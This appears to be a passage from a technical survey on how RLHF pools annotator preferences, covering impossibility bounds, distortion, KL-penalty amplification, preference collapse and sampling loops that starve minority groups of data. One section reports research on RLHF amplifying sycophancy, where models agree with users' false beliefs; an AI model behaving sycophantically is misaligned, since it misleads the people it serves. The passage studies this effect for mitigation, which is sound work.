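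Their own method estimates a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. The spread widened when they combined the two halves, so a developer could use it to find out that annotators disagree, but not who disagrees with whom.

### The impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward model must fit a group. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is just the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing A, which is 0.7 for M and N. The rewards are weighted sums of features, with weights φ* in the pooled model and φ_u* in a model for group u alone. The bound is

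‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D).

Here η(u) is the group's share and D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector. The number ε is the diversity between u and some group j, minus the largest diversity between j and any group other than u. With only two groups, ε is the diversity between them.

For N, ε · (1 − η) is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the distance between the pooled probability of 0.66 and N's own probability of 0.10. For M, it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the distance from 0.66 to 0.80. The logistic curve has a slope of at most one quarter, so a gap of 0.56 in probability requires a gap of at least 4 × 0.56 = 2.24 in the reward difference. The actual gap in the example is 2.86.

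Their main theorem carries this over to the policy. The "alignment gap" is how much worse a group does, by its own reward minus the KL cost, under the pooled policy than under a policy trained for that group alone. Chakraborty and colleagues show that

alignment gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L) · ε · (1 − η(u)) / D²,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and L is a constant that depends on the policy. A strong penalty makes the bound small, since neither policy can then move far from the reference policy. The exact form deserves less trust than the direction. The outline of the proof starts from the square of the difference in rewards, which would lead one to expect a square on ε · (1 − η(u)) as well, and the printed theorem has none.

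This impossibility result rules out a single reward model that suits every group perfectly when groups disagree. It doesn't show that pooling is worse than any other way of choosing one policy for everybody. The bound depends mostly on how unusual N's preferences are, and less on N's size. As N's share shrinks from 20% to 1%, the factor 1 − η(u) rises only from 0.80 to 0.99.

Chakraborty and colleagues then tested majority-group bias directly by varying the ratio of two groups in the training data. GPT-4 simulated the annotators under two sets of instructions, and the language model was Tulu 2 with 7 billion parameters. The accuracies below come from their test, except for the last column, which averages the two groups' accuracies weighted by their shares of the training data.

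| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Groups weighted equally | Groups weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs as the ratio goes from 1:1 to 2:1. The derivation for one pair predicts this kind of pattern, because the reward model's ranking of a pair changes only when the pooled probability crosses one half, and further imbalance only widens the difference between the two rewards. A developer who tested the model on users in the same proportions as the training data would see about 69% accuracy at both 1:1 and 10:1, and would have no reason to suspect that accuracy for the minority had fallen by 28 points. Simulated annotators follow their instructions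 more uniformly than people do, and each group had only ten test users, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real groups.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. The trained policy wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. This is puzzling because a review can be both positive and short, and the majority was largely indifferent to length. If two reviews were equally positive, the majority would split about evenly between them and the minority would choose the shorter one, so pooling alone should have produced a mild preference for short reviews. Perhaps longer reviews also scored as more positive, or the policy training overrode this weak preference.

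### How much average welfare is lost

Supporters of the utilitarian standard might accept a poor result for N if pooling served people well on average. Gölz and colleagues measure how well it does so with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

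In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))). The number k, which the distortion papers write as β, expresses how reliably people choose what they like better. Offered the best and the worst possible response, somebody with k = 1 picks the best 73% of the time, and somebody with k = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

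d(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

The guarantee is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.53 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10, so it gets worse as people choose more reliably. People choose less consistently between responses they value almost equally, so inconsistency in their choices carries information about how strongly they prefer one response to another. When everyone always picks the response they like better, their choices no longer carry that information.

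The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose k = 5 and 20% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all others. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others. People choose the special response over any other with probability 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, which is almost exactly one half. Comparisons between two of the other responses are even too. The dataset looks like coin tosses, so no method can find the special response among many, even though its average utility is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08.

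Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of the comparisons against those of any other allowed policy, and its distortion is exactly d(k). RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about k for large k and at most d(k)² when there is no constraint on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. With such a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. The same bounds apply to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this model. Nash learning would still not help N in the sleep-advice example, because A wins 66% of comparisons and the unconstrained Nash policy always gives A.

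The exponential case depends on comparisons with a response that the policy will hardly ever give. Let k = 5, and suppose a 3% minority has a utility of 1 for response Y and 0 for responses X and Z, while the majority has utilities of 0.2 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z. Y then wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z, and X wins 3.2%. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X. This does harm only if the policy can't readily give Z, as when the reference policy almost never produces Z and the KL limit keeps it rare. The policy then has to choose between X and Y, and it chooses Y, with an average utility of 0.03 instead of 0.19. Pooling can therefore also produce a bias against the majority.

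Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the responses in the comparisons come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, where they analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the learned scores within a fixed range. For a representative strength of the KL penalty, they find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to k · B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions match, distortion is proportional to k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

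Because B is a logarithm, a response that is a thousand times as common in the comparisons as under the reference policy gives a B of only about 6.9. This fits the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The two papers are compatible because the exponential case, though real, requires unusual data. Developers who collect comparisons from their current policy are closer to the favourable case than those who reuse a dataset of other models' responses.

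The phrase "decent utilitarian aligner" in the later paper's subtitle describes the result fairly, but the result does little to protect a minority. A policy can have a distortion of 1 and still give every member of N the wrong response, as long as M gains enough. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. They show that a system given each user's group memberships can approach the limit d(k) for every group at once, even if the groups overlap, with one comparison per person. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from its members, so a group of 5% needs a total dataset four times as large as a group of 20% does for the same precision. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated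 comparisons, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under Nash learning.

### What developers would have to know about annotators

Shirali and colleagues ask what information would let a developer find the single policy with the highest average reward. They choose the average partly because adding a constant to all the rewards of one type of user doesn't change which policy is best on average. Such a constant changes none of that type's choices, but it can change which type is worst off, and therefore which policy a max-min objective selects. Under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only way to combine rewards that avoids this problem. A developer who uses another rule has to decide what counts as zero reward for each type.

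The average reward is out of reach when every comparison is anonymous, but it helps to know that two comparisons came from the same person, even if nothing else is known about that person. Suppose that everyone in the sleep-advice example answers twice, independently. The chance of choosing A both times is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.1², or 51.4%. If everybody were alike and chose A with probability 0.66, it would be only 43.6%. The excess reveals how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues use it to estimate the variance V of the reward difference across people, and then replace DPO's formula for the pooled probability with

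q ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where m is the average reward difference and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term.

In their simulation with three equally common types, this correction moved the policy closer to the best one. It works less well when a small group has strong preferences. When M gains 0.6 from A and N loses 3, the correction at its theoretical strength moves the estimate from +0.10 to about +0.14, further from the true average of −0.12. The formula accounts for how widely preferences are spread, but not for a few people being far out on one side.

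Rankings are another way to get several linked judgements from one person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

With still more information, the developer can recover the average exactly. If one member of every type judges each pair, the developer can keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, so the probability that everyone chooses A, divided by the probability that everyone chooses B, is e raised to the sum of their reward differences. In the example with a loss of 3, a panel of four members of M and one of N represents the population. All five choose A with probability 0.82% and B with probability 1.50%. The logarithm of this ratio is −0.60, which divided by five gives the correct average,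 −0.12.

Almost 98% of these panels, however, disagree and contribute nothing. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three annotator types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and converges on the right answer must discard the disagreements. Developers can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the data, but they then need to know each annotator's type and to train and store several models.

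In a test with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of all three types ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, and one trained only on unanimous choices ranked 93.9% correctly. For policies trained directly on the choices, accuracy was 67.4% with pooled choices and 71.7% with unanimous ones. The improvement is modest and would have been expensive with real annotators, because the researchers kept sampling choices from the three types for each pair until all three agreed.

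## How policy training turns a lean into near-exclusion

In the sleep-advice example, the pooled reward model scores A 0.66 above B, which corresponds to people choosing A 66% of the time. A policy trained on that reward can still give A in 99.9% of its responses. This can happen even if the reward model has no errors, because the training objective causes the exaggeration.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

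For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise

sum over y of π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

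With only two responses, the result is easier to read as odds. If q is the pooled probability of choosing A, exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals q/(1 − q), so

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

Training raises the pooled odds to the power 1/β and multiplies the result by the reference policy's odds. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. The pooled odds are 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94 to 1. At β = 1, the policy matches the pooled choices. At β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power and become about 760 to 1. The last two columns show how often members of each group get the response they would have chosen.

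| β | Policy gives A | Group M | Group N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 55% | 43% |
| 1 | 66% | 60% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 78% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 80% | 10% |

Developers have a legitimate reason to lower β. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the share of all users who get their preferred response from 55% to 66%.

Low values of β are fairly common. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. These values are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, and the paper's rewards are yes-or-no judgements against written criteria. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a β of 0.01 would turn a 51–49 split into 98–2.

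The result changes little when there are more than two kinds of response. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies models that settle on a single problem-solving strategy, derives a lower bound on the final share of the highest-reward option. At β = 0.1, a kind of response that starts with a 1% share and has a reward 0.66 higher than every other kind ends up with a share of at least 88%.

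The KL penalty keeps every response possible, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that it prevents collapse. But B is possible at a probability of one in 760 as well as at one in three, and at one in 760 a member of N who asks for sleep advice a few times will probably never see it.

Real training can also miss π*. Maximising the objective means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is small when a policy leaves out something that π* would sometimes produce. Lambert calls this tendency to concentrate on one peak of the target mode seeking, and it matters when the model cannot represent the target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with eight tiny language models that predict each symbol only from the one before. At β = 0.02, the trained policies produced valid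 outputs 99.6% of the time, but their average KL divergence from the target, measured over the target's outputs, was 5.86. Policies of the same kind could have reached a divergence of 0.95, though with only 43% valid outputs. Large language models are far more flexible, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it "preference collapse" when a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. A low β is one cause, but they show that collapse can also happen at β = 1 if the reference policy is lopsided. In the sleep-advice example, if the reference policy gives A 99% of the time, the trained policy gives A 99.5% of the time. If the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time, the trained policy gives A 2% of the time, even though the majority prefers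 A. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same family does not help, because the reference policy's odds still multiply the result.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference policy. One response was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks with each token (the word fragments a language model generates one by one).

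That explanation also weakens the finding as evidence about people's tastes. Even if a policy writes a long plan for better sleep half of the time, any particular long plan is much less probable than a particular short sentence. The experiment measured the probability of a particular plan, but a minority that likes long plans cares about how often the policy writes any long plan.

A low β also has a partial defence. Xiao and colleagues point out that the learned rewards may be on the wrong scale, in which case dividing them by β could bring them closer to the true ones. If the pooled model understated every reward difference by a factor of ten, β = 0.1 would correct this exactly. But they also say that reward models typically overfit. Overfitting tends to make a model too confident, which would call for a β above 1.

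### A regulariser that restores the proportions

Xiao and colleagues looked for a bonus R that would make the best policy reproduce the reward model's own proportions, with π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). The objective is now to maximise the sum of π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))]. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative

r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π)

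must be the same for every response. Matching requires r(y) = log π(y) + constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants make no difference because each adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its responses. In the sleep-advice example, let p be the probability of A. The benefit of raising p slightly is 0.66 − log(p/(1 − p)), which reaches zero at p = 0.66.

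The regulariser is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible text the same probability. This is a very poor reference policy for language because almost every possible text is gibberish. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has 50,272 tokens to choose from at each step. With the regulariser, its perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,343, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. One sample from the other model, Llama-2-7B, consisted largely of the word "thank".

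They therefore switched to a conditional version, which applies −log π where the reference policy's probability is at least a threshold α and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They tested α values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A whole response almost never has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens, a case their theorem about whole responses does not cover.

They trained on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons and sampled pairs of responses to test prompts. The "preference matching divergence" is the average KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's relative probabilities for the two responses, so zero would be a perfect match. The table compares ordinary RLHF with the best of the three thresholds.

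| Model | β | Ordinary RLHF | Preference matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The abstract's "29% to 41%" combines the Llama figure at β = 1 with the OPT figure at β = 0.1. The improvement is consistent, but the policies are still far from preference matching. For comparison, a policy that always gave the less popular response in the sleep-advice example would have a divergence of only 1.08. Entropy also fell at β = 1, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama, even though the method is built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that were already probable.

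Average response length more than doubled in the same Llama runs, from 108 to 254. This may be partly because the method matches proportions over individual texts rather than over kinds of response. Suppose A can sensibly be written in ten ways and B in a thousand, and each version of A scores 0.66 above each version of B. Exact matching would then produce A only 2% of the time. This problem doesn't show up in the example with two responses, but it could be serious wherever groups disagree about length or detail.

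### Work since 2024

The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania. A follow-up by Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, makes preference matching a formal requirement and proves that a matching distribution exists only if the pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Choices between two responses always fit, but with three responses, the pooled choices of a mixed population often don't. Suppose the sleep-advice example has a third response, C, and that 80% of M and 90% of N would choose B over it. If each group's choices fit the model separately, 94% of M and 50% of N would choose A over C. The pooled odds are then 1.9 to 1 for A over B and 4.6 to 1 for B over C. Under the model, these imply odds of 8.8 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 5.8 to 1, so no policy can match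 all three.

The earlier paper proves that the policy RLHF produces does not satisfy preference matching. The follow-up states that RLHF does satisfy it, but this result concerns the proportions implied by the reward model, so both papers are right. The follow-up also finds that RLHF fails a separate requirement, fairness between subgroups, when choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Another of its proposals would make the lean worse. When several annotators judge a pair, it recommends training only on the majority's verdict, which guarantees that a response that beats every other one ranks first. In the sleep-advice example, every label would then favour A, and the loss would put no limit on the reward difference.

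Other researchers have proposed changing the objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so a developer would first have to decide what "in proportion" means. Using exp(r) as the reward would give 66% again. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also describes training reasoning models towards a target distribution, and cites earlier work showing that an entropy bonus may not prevent collapse once a policy has become confident in an inferior solution.

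### What each group gets from matching

Even perfect matching helps a minority only partly. Compared with "always A", it raises N's figure from 10% to 37% and lowers M's from 80% to 60%. N still gets the wrong response more often than not, because the policy gives responses in the right proportions but without regard to who is asking.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the policy is for. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a language model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The chain needs to know how customers' preferences divide, so a model that exaggerates the majority gives it bad advice. Someone who asks for help with their own sleep doesn't need a representative sample of other people's preferences. But matching does keep the policy producing B, which matters for the data it later collects. Xiao and colleagues call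 for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer, because on other prompts the policy would reproduce the mistakes of annotators who chose a wrong answer.

### When training amplifies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a different tilt in the reward. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that a user has expressed. Their main theorem, however, applies to any trait of a response. Let a be the share of the reference policy's responses that have the trait, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the responses with and without it. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) Then

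change in the trait's share = a · (1 − a) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

This follows from the formula for π*, since training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z. A trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. For the trait "one plain sentence" in the sleep-advice example, at β = 1, a is 0.5, m₁ is 1.94, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.47, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 66%.

This algebra doesn't depend on why the reward favours the trait, which could be because annotators enjoy flattery or because most of them belong to M. Shapira and colleagues also show that, if the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, responses with the trait have the higher average reward exactly when their average log-odds of beating responses without it are positive. In the sleep-advice example, changing only N's share of the comparisons from 20% to half moves these log-odds from +0.66 to −0.20, which reverses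 the style that training amplifies.

If the reward model does not fit the choices exactly, as is common with mixed populations, the result requires the average log-odds to exceed a margin of ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between the two kinds of response, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the margin is 0.22, and a lean of 0.66 exceeds it.

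Average rewards determine which style training favours only when β is large. When β is small, the few highest-scoring responses matter most. Suppose every A response scores 0.66, while 99% of B responses score 0 and 1% score 2. Training favours A at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 B's share exceeds 99.9%. A minority's preferred style can therefore become dominant if the majority also likes its best examples.

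Shapira and colleagues extend the analysis to best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N sampling can exclude a minority faster than a KL penalty does. In the sleep-advice example, the best of ten samples is B only if all ten are B, which happens about one time in a thousand. The method uses only the ranking of the rewards, so a pooled split of 51–49 gives the same result as 66–34.

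Their experiments support the predicted direction for sycophancy. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of samples grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. No experiment varied the annotators' group shares, so the algebra is the only evidence for majority-group bias.

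They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops a trait from spreading, which is a penalty of β · log(m₁/m₀) on responses that have the trait. In the sleep-advice example, the penalty equals 0.66 at any β. It cancels the lean, returning the policy to the reference policy's 50–50 split rather than the 66–34 split in people's preferences. That makes sense for false agreement, which nobody should want more of, but less sense for a style that most users like.

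### Rewards normalised within a batch

The results so far describe where training would end up if it found the best policy. The algorithm can add a bias of its own on the way there, as Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue about GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. In its name, group relative policy optimisation, "group" means a batch of responses to one prompt, not a group of people. GRPO samples the batch, scores every response and computes

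advantage = (reward − batch mean) / batch standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the strength of the preference. In a batch with equal numbers of A and B, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the pooled reward difference is 0.66 or 0.04, so a small difference pushes the policy as hard as a large one.

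Wang and colleagues consider users whose rewards follow different distributions. Suppose responses to the majority typically earn 0.8 and responses to a minority 0.3. If normalisation mixes the two in a ratio of four to one, the mean is 0.7, and an ordinary response to a minority user is treated as a poor one. In the algorithm they present, however, each batch comes from a single user's profile, so this mixing should not occur.

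They also give a numerical example with rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For a preference type with pass rate ρ, the average size of its advantages is 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)). That is 1.0 for a pass rate of 50% but only 0.6 for 10% or 90%, so types that are very hard or very easy to satisfy have less influence on the policy. A rare type loses influence this way only if it is also unusually hard or easy to satisfy, and a majority type that is very easy to satisfy loses influence in the same way.

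P-GRPO replaces the batch statistics with the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for the same preference type. It needs to store only three running numbers per type. In the pass-or-fail example, this does not change the average size of the advantages, because a type's history has the same mean ρ and standard deviation √(ρ(1 − ρ)) that the formula assumed. It does help with small batches. At a pass rate of 10%, there is a 43% chance that all eight responses in a batch fail, and GRPO then provides no learning signal. P-GRPO still gives those responses negative advantages, because their rewards are below the type's past mean.

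The main test used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, received a user's profile and viewing history and had to pick which of four films the user watched next. Wang and colleagues sorted users into clusters by age, gender and occupation. The gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the clusters the model predicted best and worst.

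| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| GRPO with a separate batch normalisation per cluster | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 |
| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters with random labels | 72.0% | 18.4 |

The gain in accuracy over GRPO with ten clusters is statistically significant and nearly disappears with random labels, so the clusters evidently carry useful information. The evidence on fairness is weaker. With ten clusters, the gap shrinks by barely one point, and a single history shared by everyone does slightly better. The gap also varies erratically with the number of clusters, partly because small clusters give noisy estimates.

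On writing tasks, two language models acting as judges preferred P-GRPO's output to GRPO's in 50–56% of comparisons for music descriptions and 67–75% for book reviews. The book-review clusters were star ratings rather than groups of people. In all these tasks, the reward was based on correct predictions or similarity to a reference text, not on a score learned from people's choices. Wang and colleagues do not report results by cluster size, so it is unknown whether the smallest clusters benefited.

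## How a majority-trained policy stops learning about the minority

At β = 0.1, the policy in the sleep-advice example gives A 99.9% of the time, which is the wrong response for most members of group N. In online learning, the same policy also generates the responses that people compare next, so they rarely see A and B together and have few chances to choose B.

### Responses, differences and people

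A preference learner can explore three things. It can vary the responses, for example by showing B more often than the policy would. It can look for how people's preferences differ by picking comparisons that separate one taste from another. For example, B is longer and more structured than A, so choices between them can't reveal whether members of N like length or headings, but comparing B with an equally long answer in plain paragraphs could. Finally, the learner can choose which people to ask, such as users whose taste it doesn't yet know.

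Learning what the minority N prefers requires both judgements from its members and comparisons that expose their preferences. If only members of the majority M compare A with B, even a million judgements provide no information about N. If members of N compare only pairs of similar one-sentence answers, their preference for long plans stays hidden. Not every difference between people needs attention. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) counts only differences that the data can barely distinguish and that would change which response is best for a user.

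In *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) discuss a case where a system explores items but not people. Recommender developers sometimes run a small trial that shows users random items, and use the average click rate to correct the rest of their data. The researchers argue that a small trial can estimate this average well and still mislead developers about the group whose tastes are furthest from it.

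### The sampling loop

If a policy gives the best response only a small probability, sampling from that policy may never produce it, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out. The same can happen to the response that a minority prefers. With a majority-trained policy, a round of online learning goes like this:

1. The reward model scores A above B, because most of the choices came from group M.
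2. Training on that reward makes B rare.
3. The policy generates the next pairs, and nearly all of them contain two versions of A.
4. People judge these pairs. Their choices contain almost no information about A against B, so any error in that estimate survives into the next round.

If the policy gives B with probability p, a sampled pair contains both A and B with probability 2p(1 − p). The table applies this formula to 10,000 sampled pairs when members of N judge a fifth of them.

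| Source of the pairs | Policy gives B | Pairs with both A and B | Of these, judged by N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 50% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Policy at β = 1 | 34% | 4,488 | 898 |
| Policy at β = 0.5 | 21% | 3,315 | 663 |
| Policy at β = 0.2 | 3.5% | 676 | 135 |
| Policy at β = 0.1 | 0.13% | 26 | 5 |

At β = 1 the loop hardly matters. At β = 0.1, five judgements have to do the work of a thousand.

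Having few useful pairs does not by itself bias the estimate. Among the 26 useful pairs, people still choose A 66% of the time on average, just as they would among 5,000. But the loop corrects an estimate much more slowly when it favours the majority's response too much than when it favours it too little. Suppose an early estimate of the pooled probability is off by ten points. If it is 56%, the policy at β = 0.1 gives B about 8% of the time, and about 1,500 of the next 10,000 pairs can correct the error. If it is 76%, the policy gives B about once in 100,000 responses, and a useful pair turns up about once in five rounds.

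The loop also makes the reward model slower to reflect changes in the users. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 comparisons of A with B, adds 10,000 sampled pairs each round, keeps all the old data and trains at β = 0.1 from the same reference policy. Then N grows from a fifth of users to half, and B becomes the more popular response. The reward model takes seven rounds to score B above A with equal sampling, but more than sixty with pairs from the policy. By comparison, Meta's character system went through 15 versions in about 15 months.

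Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this kind of sampling can fail for a very long time. They analyse online DPO with two possible responses and one new comparison per round. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy under which, with a constant probability, every policy falls short of the best one by at least 1/8 of a reward point for the first

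½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

That is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 260 at β = 0.02 and more than 130,000 at β = 0.01. This is because the reference policy almost never gives the better response, so people rarely get the chance to prefer it.

Their theorem has no user groups and concerns the response that is best for the whole population, which is A in the sleep-advice example. It still matters for the minority, because a third response that would make a Pareto improvement possible may be just as rare. If the policy gives that response once in 100,000 times, 10,000 pairs will usually not contain it.

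### The closest theorem, from recommender systems

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove a result about a recommender that learns too little about a minority. The recommender uses a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and assumes that a few patterns of taste explain most of the ratings. In a table that the paper calls a majority–minority matrix, the two groups like entirely different items, and each rates the other's items at zero.

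A pattern's singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. If eight members of M rate A at 1 and B at 0, and two members of N do the reverse, M's pattern has a singular value of √8 (about 2.83) and N's has √2 (about 1.41). A "loss-tolerant" learner drops every pattern whose singular value is at most α. With α = 2, it keeps only M's pattern, so it estimates zero for both items for members of N and breaks the tie by recommending A, the more popular item. With α = 1, it keeps both patterns and recommends everyone their favourite.

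Theorem 3.1 generalises this example. If α lies between the strongest minority pattern and the weakest majority pattern, every majority user gets their favourite item and every minority user gets an item that they rate at zero. The proof is simpler when the groups' tastes are completely separate, but the same thing can happen when they overlap. If each user's ratings are their group's choice probabilities from the sleep-advice example, the singular values are 2.39 and 1.17, and a learner that keeps one pattern still ranks A first for all ten people.

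The assumption about the gap between the groups is more restrictive. If the eight members of M had eight unrelated favourites, each of their patterns would have a singular value of 1, and the learner would drop those patterns before N's. So the theorem applies to a large group only if its members broadly agree.

Fedorova and colleagues call α the "exploration limit" because it represents the point at which a recommender stops gathering ratings. However, their model has only one round, in which the learner receives a compressed version of the full table and makes recommendations from it. The learner never chooses which items to show in order to collect ratings. The theorem therefore proves that a learner with too little information fails the minority, but not that its own recommendations keep it uninformed. A preliminary result in the same paper is closer to the sampling loop. If the learner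 has never seen a minority user rate a minority item positively, the simplest table that fits its data gives those items a rating of zero for everybody. In one of the paper's examples, missing 2 of 100 entries is enough to cause this.

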